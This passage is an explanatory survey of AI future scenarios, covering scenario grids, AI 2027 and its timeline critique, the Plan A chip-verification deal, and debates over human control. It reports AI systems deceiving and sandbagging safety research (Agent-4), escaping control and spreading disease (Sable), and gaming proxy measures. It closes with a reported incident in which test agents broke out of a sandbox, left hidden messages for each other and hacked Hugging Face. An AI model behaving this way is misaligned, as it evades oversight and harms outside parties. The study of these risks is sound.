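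Some of the rules also rest on debatable judgements. Governments might start an arms race long before anyone has automated research, because they expect it or fear that a rival will get it first. The rule about the leading developer, which seems purely logical, works only if the leader is American. If a Chinese company were two years ahead of everyone, America's lead would be under a year, and the rule would exclude that scenario unless it included an international agreement.

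The centre says it left out the harmless version of the open-model scenario "not because it is unlikely", but because misuse matters more to policymakers and it wanted to keep the set manageable. This omission makes sense for a government preparing for cyberattacks, but it makes the set a poor basis for deciding whether to ban powerful open models, because that decision depends heavily on how often companies could release them without a disaster.

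*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) arranges its five finished scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. Each scenario has two endings.

| Scenario | What happens | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI hits technical limits and settles into narrower uses | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate with capable AI agents | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
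| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | America and China compete with state-backed projects | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | AI automates AI research, and superintelligence follows | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

The two endings share a beginning and split at an event. In Plateau, the fictional company FrontierAI bets on an enormous training run in 2027. In A Bright Winter, the new system is only slightly better than the old one. AI shares crash, but people keep using cheap and modest AI, including open models that are mostly older or smaller.

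In Decentralised Mayhem, the bet succeeds. Four months later a competitor releases a similar system that anyone can download, with safeguards meant to survive tampering. By December a group has removed the safeguards, and criminals use the system to hack shops, logistics networks and local governments. Unlike a row of yes/no answers, this story lets a reader question each step, such as whether the competitor would publish a system it knew was good at finding security flaws.

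The centre also showed its drafts to 20 experts from universities, charities, think tanks and governments. In the first version of Arms Race, the competition led to war. Some experts thought the two sides might instead settle into a long standoff, so the centre wrote both endings.

### One question instead of nine

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) use a single question instead of a grid in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They ask how capable the best AI systems will be in 2030, describe four classes of answer, and compare each to an older technology. One of their measures is how long a human expert would need for the software tasks that AI can complete more than half the time.

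| Class | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | It levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | It keeps doubling at the same rate | 24 days | Computer chips over five decades |
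| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | More than a month | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Small differences in the assumed pace lead to very different results by 2030, because each doubling builds on the one before. AI might also improve at some things and not others, so each class has two variants. In Forgetful AI, a variant of Progress Continues, systems are creative and can follow long plans but can't retain anything new they learn on the job. In Digital-Only AI, systems do professional work on a computer, while robots lag far behind. AGI and superintelligence are the two variants of Progress Accelerates.

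The paper uses evidence up to October 2025, and one of its figures was soon out of date. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that by February 2026, when the paper came out, AI could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with a 50% success rate. That is three times the task length at which Hobbs and colleagues had imagined progress stalling. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level on this measure.

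None of the five British scenarios includes a plateau. Their scores run between the lowest and highest outcomes that the office finds plausible for 2030, and even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than the systems of 2026. The office expects AI to become the main source of Britain's productivity growth. Officials who rely on that expectation should also test their plans against Progress Stalls.

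The OECD paper's scenarios describe what AI can do, with little on who owns it or what happens to workers. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would both fit into the paper's Progress Continues scenario.

### Playing it out

A grid shows where the world might end up but not how people would behave on the way. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game developed by Shahar Avin and other researchers, players act as governments and AI companies. They decide what to develop and which policies to adopt, negotiate with each other, and deal with the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 of these games. They often saw players reach international agreements that proved fragile, and they saw unexpected crises change the course of a game.

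A fragile agreement is easy to miss in a grid that shows only whether countries have an agreement. Players in a game can also produce a scenario that a strike-out rule excludes. If two teams start an arms race over a technology that neither has, the people who wrote the rule against that scenario will at least have to explain why real governments would behave differently.

Games have limits too, and are better evidence that a path is possible than that it is likely. The designers decide which technologies exist and how dangerous it is to rush them, and the person playing the American president doesn't have to win an election. If most games ended in a race, that might reflect the rules and the players more than how the American and Chinese governments would act.

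### Can a set of scenarios be wrong?

All three teams decline to say how likely their scenarios are. A sceptic could object that this means they can't be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues, for example, have scenarios both for AI stalling and for superintelligence arriving.

The teams can reply that they built the scenarios to test policies. Suppose British officials want to fund retraining with income tax for people who lose office jobs. The plan works in Augmented Growth, where unemployment is stable and wages are rising. It fails in Transformation Economy, because income tax revenue falls while the cost of benefits rises, and many retrained workers still can't find jobs. The officials can learn under what conditions their plan would fail without knowing how likely either future is.

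But fixing the plan may cost money. Imagine that a reserve fund would cost £1 billion, save £10 billion in the Transformation Economy scenario and be useless otherwise. It is worth paying for only if the chance of something like that scenario is above 10 per cent. If the scenarios come without probabilities, officials will have to guess that chance, perhaps without noticing. Only measures that help in every scenario avoid this problem. The 2023 British report suggested a few, such as teaching more people to use AI safely.

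The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios. In 2030 nobody will be able to say exactly which one came true, which is a good reason not to put a probability on a whole scenario. Forecasters could still estimate the chance of separate parts, such as AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030 or unemployment reaching a certain level, and people could score those forecasts later. Officials could still use the full scenarios to test their policies.

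The teams still give some indication of which futures they consider likely. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which presents the same five scenarios to policymakers, calls futures without disruption "unlikely". Hobbs and colleagues report that the experts they consulted expected something like Progress Slows or Progress Continues, although all of them found a wide range of outcomes plausible.

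A set of scenarios without probabilities can also fail, if something important happens that it left out. If AI had stopped improving in the summer of 2026, the British set would have missed it. The OECD paper covers almost everything from a standstill to superintelligence, so it is much less likely to miss what happens. But a government can't prepare equally for all of that, and the paper gives little help in deciding what to prepare for first.

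## How is a single detailed story such as AI 2027 built?

A writer can also commit to one path and work through it period by period, so that each event must follow from earlier ones. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which produced it. His four co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material as a story.

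Kokotajlo had tried something similar in 2021, when he wrote predictions for each year up to 2026. He had meant to continue to AGI but "chickened out", he writes in an introduction that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team knew of no good scenario that followed events to the end.

### Writing it twice

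The authors wrote the months up to mid-2025, then the next period, and carried on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on three main inputs:

- For 2025 and 2026 the authors mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.
- They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, a kind of wargame.
- More than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of experts, though some of them saw only parts of the text.

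Someone writing a scenario period by period has to explain how China caught up, while a team filling in a grid can just write "China is close behind" in one cell. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the best American AI model in February 2027. The story prepares for this over the previous year. Export controls leave China short of chips, its leaders decide to catch up, and the American company's security is too weak to stop a determined state. The model takes up about three terabytes, so the thieves copy roughly 100 gigabytes from each of 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid an obvious spike in traffic, and finish in under two hours.

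A security expert could check whether this would work, but most of the later events are much harder to check. AI 2027 says its forecast is far better grounded up to the end of 2026, because after that AI starts to speed up AI research and the old trends no longer apply. It says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower.

*AI 2027* is both a scenario and a forecast. It acknowledges that it depicts one of many possible futures, but it also presents its story as a best guess and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy."

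### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that prioritizes building AI systems to help with AI research, hoping to start an intelligence explosion. AI 2027 measures the company's progress by how much faster it finds better ways of training AI than it would without AI's help.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
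|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Writes code well under close supervision | 1.5 times normal |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders, quickly and cheaply | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research, with a little human guidance | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human at AI research | 50 times |

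These increases are small relative to the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which AI 2027 compares to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast because the company also has to choose good experiments and find enough chips to run them. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace, so even in June overall progress is only about five times normal.

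AI 2027 also predicts that each burst of progress will run out. Suppose the cost of training a certain model normally halves every year. If progress were 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before researchers ran out of improvements.

Meanwhile OpenBrain is losing control of its systems. It mainly trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where it can check the answer. Agent-4 therefore learns to look honest without being reliably honest. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to share those goals.

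Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes the copies better at some safety research. Noise should make a system worse, so Agent-4 may have been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The evidence is not conclusive, and a rival Chinese company is only two months behind.

### One leak, two endings

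In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government joins OpenBrain's managers on a committee that has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits at that decision.

In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of AI, but Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their introduction to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Kokotajlo, describe the outcome as an irreversible concentration of power.

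The team wrote the race ending of AI 2027 by asking at each step what seemed most plausible. They then wanted a more hopeful ending, so they went back to the same branching point and looked for the most likely route to a future in which people stay in control. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, and the two branches don't imply that the endings are equally likely.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, praises the work but calls the race ending the only realistic one. It criticizes the slowdown ending for containing "wildly optimistic miracles". Lucky events are hard to avoid when a writer chooses the outcome first, though this doesn't show that the race ending is likely.

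Readers who disagree with the story can often point to the assumption they reject. In March 2027, for instance, OpenBrain lets its AI reason in long strings of numbers instead of written English. These can carry more than a thousand times as much information, but people can't read them. AI 2027 acknowledges that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, researchers will notice misalignment much more easily and the story should be more hopeful. It also invited readers to write their own versions from the point where they think the original goes wrong, and promised prizes for the best.

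### The curve that reached infinity

The most detailed criticism concerns the dates. AI 2027 comes with a computer model to support its claim that a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the best human coder's work faster and cheaply, could arrive in 2027. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) examined the code and concluded that the model was badly justified.

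The model starts from the same measure as the OECD paper, the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and uses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But the modellers required an 80 per cent success rate, which gave a task length of 15 minutes in early 2025, and assumed that this length would at first double in 4.5 months. Lifland thought AI would need to complete ten-year tasks to count as a superhuman coder, while his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic thought tasks of a month and a half would be enough.

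Ten doublings would take AI from 15 minutes to 256 hours, or about a month and a half of full-time work. If every doubling took 4.5 months, this would take 45 months. But the modellers gave roughly 40 per cent probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The doublings would then take 4.5, 4.05, 3.65 months and so on, and all ten would take about 29 months.

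The trouble comes if the curve continues. When each doubling is 10 per cent shorter, the total time for all of them, however many there are, never exceeds 4.5 divided by 0.1, which is 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity by then. In symbols, the task length after t months is

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the starting length, T₀ is the time the first doubling takes and α is the reduction, here 0.1. The power is negative, so H(t) becomes infinite when t reaches T₀/α and the bracket falls to zero.

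The starting task length, H₀, has no effect on this date. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today needs a strong argument for the shape of its curve.

A curve that goes to infinity at some point can still be a useful approximation within the range it was made for, and the modellers stopped using this one once AI reached their threshold. titotal accepts this defence in principle but found little evidence for the curve even within that range. The modellers also chose the 10 per cent reduction without allowing for uncertainty, although it strongly affects the result.

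titotal raised several other problems:

- The modellers called their alternative curve exponential, but it also grew faster than exponentially, because they separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research.
- When titotal ran that speed-up backwards, it implied that AI progress was already about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution was 3 to 30 per cent.
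- A more elaborate version of the model seemed to rely on past scores from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. In fact the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement.
- A widely shared graph of the predicted progress did not come from the model at all.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted well. But by 2030 one curve had reached infinity, and the other had reached only a few months.

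### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied on the day the critique appeared and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He agreed that the graph was misleading and that the team should have explained the "exponential" curve and the RE-Bench dates better. He also dropped one argument for the superexponential curve, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them. titotal had shown that this change, if it mattered at all, made recent progress look faster than it was.

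Lifland had already revised the model by then. The new version allowed for uncertainty about how much shorter each doubling gets, and its median date for a superhuman coder was 2029 or 2030, depending on the method. It still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of one by the end of 2027. In a note added to *AI 2027* in July 2025, the team said that updates had moved the median a year and a half later, and in December they replaced the faulty graph with one from an actual run of the model.

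Lifland kept the superexponential curve. He argued that a person who can do a 100-year task needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one, but going from one-day to ten-day tasks may take many. titotal doubted that this applied to AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland also defended using his judgement where data were missing, because leaving out an important factor is a choice too. AI Futures Project's longer reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, still rejected most of the criticisms.

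titotal has the better argument about the curve. Eleven data points can't show which of several very different curves is right, and Lifland admits that the choice was fairly arbitrary. But the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility doesn't depend on the superexponential curve. Lifland says that someone who accepts the rest of the model but is very confident in ruling out that curve should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10 per cent. One of titotal's own illustrations also supports the claim. If the faster doubling of 2024 and 2025 continued, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029. titotal doesn't endorse that projection, and AI might reach either threshold and still be a poor researcher.

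Other readers argued about what to do with a flawed model. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz valued the critique but thought it sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben West asked what better model people should base their decisions on if they rejected this one. Gregory Lewis suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving *AI 2027*'s very little weight. Another commenter pointed out that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake America's.

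titotal's advice was to choose plans that work across a very wide range of outcomes and won't backfire if a forecast is badly wrong. Lifland largely agreed, but thought nobody could do this without some idea of how likely the outcomes are. Someone deciding whether to finish a four-year degree, for example, doesn't need to know if AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2031, but should care whether the chance of it arriving before graduation is 2 per cent or 50 per cent.

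### Which year did they mean?

The title "AI 2027" also misled people. It referred to the year its writers thought most likely for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance to 2027, 15 per cent to 2028 and 10 per cent each to 2029 and 2030, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI arrives later. The median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50 per cent.

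AI 2027 explained this in a footnote, and its authors added a more prominent note in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings". The confusion is understandable, because a story has to put each event in a particular month and can't easily show that the author would be unsurprised if it happened four years later. Even if the authors had set the story in their median year, they would have been choosing one date from a wide range. titotal's main complaint was that a vivid story and sophisticated-looking graphs had persuaded some people to base life decisions on a weak model.

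The same detail let titotal find the mistakes. If AI 2027 had said only that AI might soon become much better at coding, titotal would have had no curve or code to check. Its authors also published their code and paid people to criticise it, which people who write more vaguely about the future rarely do. But most readers of the story will never hear about the corrections.

### A plan in place of a prediction

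In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the authors think should happen. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum names six of them: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

The story begins in much the same world as *AI 2027*, with companies heading for an intelligence explosion. Without government action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but America and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the point was to spread the most dangerous stretch of development over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

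The new scenario *Plan A* follows an unusual rule, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote small parts of *Plan A*. America makes only good decisions, but every other country behaves believably, which includes trying to cheat when it has a reason to. The scenario therefore had to explain why China would accept a deal with America, but not why an American president would want one.

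In Plan A, China has reason to accept a deal with America because it also fears losing control of AI and is behind, so an enforced tie is better for it than defeat. *AI 2027* uses the same reasoning, but there China sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August 2027 and gets nowhere. Plan A differs in that America wants the deal.

Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. It relies on controlling the specialised chips that train and run advanced AI:

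1. Both countries control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are difficult to hide, and sales records help them trace the rest.
3. They move the chips to approved data centres, where each side can inspect what the other is doing.

The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Some of the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but the authors think engineers could have it ready in one or two years. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

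That leaves 1.5 per cent of the chips, which China might use for a secret project. The authors calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so the agreement can't safely last forever. It might also collapse for political reasons, as arms control treaties have, and better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous AI easier to train in secret. For these reasons, the authors want a slowdown of about a decade rather than a permanent halt.

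During that decade, both countries raise the permitted level of AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as good as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment. The plan allows the pause to continue if alignment remains unsolved. The economy still grows enormously, and the government pays people who no longer have jobs. Alexander calls this part the team's "pleasant fantasy", and it resembles the abundance story.

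Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish nearly all their AI research, so that outsiders can check it and no company gets far ahead. He wants the slowdown to be reversible. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the new centres would make a new race even faster than the one the deal had prevented, so the two countries would destroy them.

### How likely is the plan, and would it work?

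The authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures give roughly a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world follows the plan and avoids total catastrophe. He compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives but thinks the alternatives are worse.

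Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* lists those alternatives as Plans B, C, D and S. In Plan D the race continues, and in Plan S governments shut down the development of advanced AI. Supporters of a shutdown can fairly ask why two governments that can find nearly every chip would let dangerous development continue at all. One answer is that a secret project would gain a greater advantage if everyone else had stopped. Another is that a shutdown would have to survive decades of changing governments.

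Publishing research makes companies easier to supervise, but it also gives new methods to anyone running a secret project. If researchers found a way to train dangerous AI on a small number of chips, counting the chips in large data centres would no longer be enough. The plan is meant to reduce this risk by getting most progress from extra computing power instead of new algorithms, so it depends partly on whether governments can steer research that way.

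A reader who commented on the team's announcement admired the detail but thought the story left out politics. The reader objected that by 2028 American leaders in the story have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and China, which seemed to the reader far from how presidential candidates think. The reader also asked why the government doesn't take over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. In *AI 2027* the president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but his advisers talk him out of it.

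The rule about America explains why this gap exists but doesn't fill it. Alexander suggests that trustworthy AI advisers could help voters and politicians make better choices, but in the story the advisers become important after the deal, so they can't explain why anyone signed it. The initial push for the deal comes from a series of shocks as AI gets more powerful, but a frightened government might just as easily race harder, as the American government does in *AI 2027*.

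Plan A is a normative scenario, so its low odds are a weak objection to it. It matters more whether the plan would work if America tried it, and whether anyone could persuade America to try. Plan A covers the first question at far greater length, with supplements on verification, secret projects and economics. Alexander hopes readers will treat Plan A as a minimum standard and ask politicians who reject it for something better.

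Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. In the July 2026 interview he said America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because much of China's progress builds on American work and would also slow down. In the story, American analysts warn that acting alone would give China a dangerous lead. Because AI 2027 sets out its steps in order, it is easy to see which one he would now change.

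But the dates in a plan can mislead readers as much as those in a prediction. In the story, the intelligence explosion begins in 2040, soon after governments give trusted AI systems control of nuclear weapons. Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow". If trustworthy AI systems said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, he would give them that time.

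## What do the scenarios assume about human control of AI?

In *Plan A*, AI systems eventually become so trustworthy that governments let them control nuclear weapons. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligent systems kill everyone. Both stories contain extremely capable machines, so the endings differ mostly because of their assumptions about control.

Most writers on the future of AI hold one of four positions on human control. Some expect a superintelligence to take over suddenly, while others expect people to lose influence gradually, perhaps without noticing. A third group thinks AI will remain a tool that people can control. The fourth position, the abundance story, usually assumes that somebody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.

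| Position | Will AI have goals nobody intended? | Will it gain power that people can't take back? | Where it parts from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Yes | Yes, by seizing it | People get no second chance after a failure |
| Slow loss of influence | Possibly | Yes, because people hand it over | People can lose control without any takeover |
| Controllable tool | Sometimes | No, if people restrict it | Being capable doesn't give a system power |
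| Solved alignment | No | Perhaps, but it will use the power as people wish | Developers can give a superintelligence the goals they intend |

### One chance to get it right

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for sudden takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies will build superintelligence unless somebody stops them.
2. They will grow it rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system performs well, but nobody knows what most of those numbers do.
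3. A system grown this way will have goals that nobody chose.
4. It will achieve those goals more easily if it controls the world's resources and people can't interfere.
5. It will be capable enough to win, and nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

The claim about goals is the least obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a superintelligence might want something that matched its developers' wishes during training but no longer does once it has more options.

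The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a story about an AI called Sable and Galvanic, the fictional company that builds it. Sable hides its plans, escapes the company's control, and acquires money and human helpers. It later spreads an engineered disease, which makes people depend on AI for treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict this particular sequence, but they do forecast that humanity would lose to such an AI. Yudkowsky often compares this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you.

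The story is useful for readers who can't imagine how software could kill anyone, because they need only one believable example. But it assumes that Sable has unwanted goals, so it gives readers who doubt that training produces such goals no reason to change their minds.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that people may have to succeed on their first attempt with a system that could take over. But he objects that researchers can still learn a great deal from weaker systems, which can fail in similar ways without killing anybody.

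Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the weaker systems' good behaviour is poor evidence about a system that could take over, because a system that can't take over has nothing to gain by trying. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't retrieve for repairs.

How much researchers can learn about dangerous systems from safe ones depends on how much more capable each system is than the last. If the difference is small, the most capable safe system should closely resemble the first dangerous one. If AI research accelerates as it does in *AI 2027*, researchers may have only weeks to study a system before its successor arrives. Someone who rejects that acceleration can accept every other step in the book's argument and still think people will have time to correct their mistakes.

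### Losing control without a war

In Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), things could go wrong without one system defeating everyone. In the quieter of his two routes, developers can train AI only on what they can measure. A police force wants less crime, but it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime, and the system might do that by discouraging people from reporting it. At first people notice and choose a better measure. As AI takes over more of the economy, its work gets harder to follow and the corrections fall behind, until people can no longer tell whether life is getting better, even though the figures keep improving.

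The other route involves systems that seek influence. Such a system would perform well in training because good performance leads people to rely on it, and its developers might not be able to tell it from one that simply does its job. Both would behave well as long as good behavior was rewarded. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack would then cause many automated systems to fail at once, and people would be unable to recover control.

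Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Their reasoning is that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and AI weakens this need in several places:

- Companies need workers and customers. If AI does the work, people have less income to spend and can no longer threaten to stop working.
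- Culture spreads through human minds, so beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to find fewer followers. If AI systems write most of what people see and increasingly communicate with each other, this check weakens.
- Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that taxes AI companies and automates its police has less reason to care what its citizens want, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs.

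Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and persuasive media, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue will be slow to regulate them. Competition keeps the process going, because a company or country that leaves slower and more expensive humans in charge falls behind.

People could lose political influence even if they still owned things, voted and had AI systems that obeyed them. They could ask these systems to warn them of the loss and help stop it, but the systems would serve separate users with conflicting interests. An AI adviser might truthfully tell a chief executive that replacing the staff will help to weaken everyone's political influence, and the chief executive might do it anyway because competitors will.

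This argument explains how people could see the danger coming and still not stop it. It doesn't show that governments couldn't stop the danger, since they have banned other profitable practices, such as child labour. The argument is strongest if governments wait until they no longer depend on their citizens, and nobody knows how long that would take. It is also hard to test, because no society has yet managed without most of its people's work.

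### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a very capable system will end up with great power. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal although both transformed society. They object that utopian and dystopian writers both treat AI as something like a separate species.

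Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which also depends on its surroundings. A program that finds security flaws better than any human is very capable, but it has little power if its operators run it on a computer with no network connection. If they give it the passwords to a bank, the same program has a great deal of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can limit the power of AI without first solving alignment, because people control the surroundings in which it operates. A system will have to work well on less important jobs before anyone trusts it with an important one. Operators can also restrict what it can access, monitor what it does and make sure they can shut it down. Researchers call such outside measures AI control.

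They also expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, because companies, professions and laws have to adapt to it. *The newsletter at a glance*, AI as Normal Technology's guide to their writing, describes one of their essays as arguing that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. The two do seem difficult to combine, because an intelligence explosion that lasted a few months would leave no time for the slow testing and adjustment that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

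A system might also gain power that nobody granted it. It could steal a password, persuade an employee to help, or behave perfectly on unimportant jobs until someone gave it an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor propose using many safeguards at once, so that a system that gets past one still meets the others, and using AI to strengthen those safeguards. People protect computers against human attackers in the same way. This works well enough for most purposes, but attackers sometimes get in.

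Other readers accept much of the forecast but object to the name. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the view as allowing for AI that gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the website LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

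Slow adoption is a good answer to Yudkowsky and Soares but a much weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario begins with useful, obedient tools that spread gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI, which would let people keep their leverage. But if AI can eventually do the supervising more cheaply too, slow adoption could still lead to the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, only later.

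### What if alignment works?

In the abundance story, AI may become more powerful than any government and still do what people want. For that to happen, someone has to discover how to give a superintelligence the right goals, check that it worked, and do both before a less careful developer builds a dangerous one. Banks was writing fiction, so he could make his Minds friendly. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* assumes that this work succeeds, and Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) lists solving alignment as a step before making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

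Amodei offers more support in a later essay on the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He wants developers to train AI on written principles that shape its character, to study its internal workings for signs of bad intentions, and to monitor it in use and publish what they find. He also doubts that training has to produce AI that single-mindedly seeks power, because models learn a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they are trained on.

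That last argument was popular before companies began to train AI heavily on long tasks. Scott Alexander recounts the dispute in *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A system that mostly imitates human writing can imitate a nice person. But if its developers then reward it for succeeding at coding or hacking, it may learn to care about success and to want whatever makes success more likely. How much of the nice character survives this later training is an empirical question, and the answer could depend on each company's methods.

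Checking whether alignment has worked is also hard, because a system that can detect that it is being watched may behave just like one that shares its developers' goals. Supporters of Amodei's approach reply that researchers can look inside the system instead of relying on its behaviour, and can use AI they already trust to examine its successors. Both are reasonable research plans, but nobody can yet try them on a system that outperforms its supervisors at everything, which is the case that matters for the abundance story.

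In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei caricatures people more worried than he is and essentially commits Anthropic to the race because others will go ahead regardless. Even a sound alignment method might fail if developers had to rush it, so optimists need a reason to expect enough time as well as a good method.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A real example of this argument came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, which carry out long series of actions with little supervision. Hundreds of them broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

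Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

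OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some agents assigned work to others, and about 700 joined the attack.

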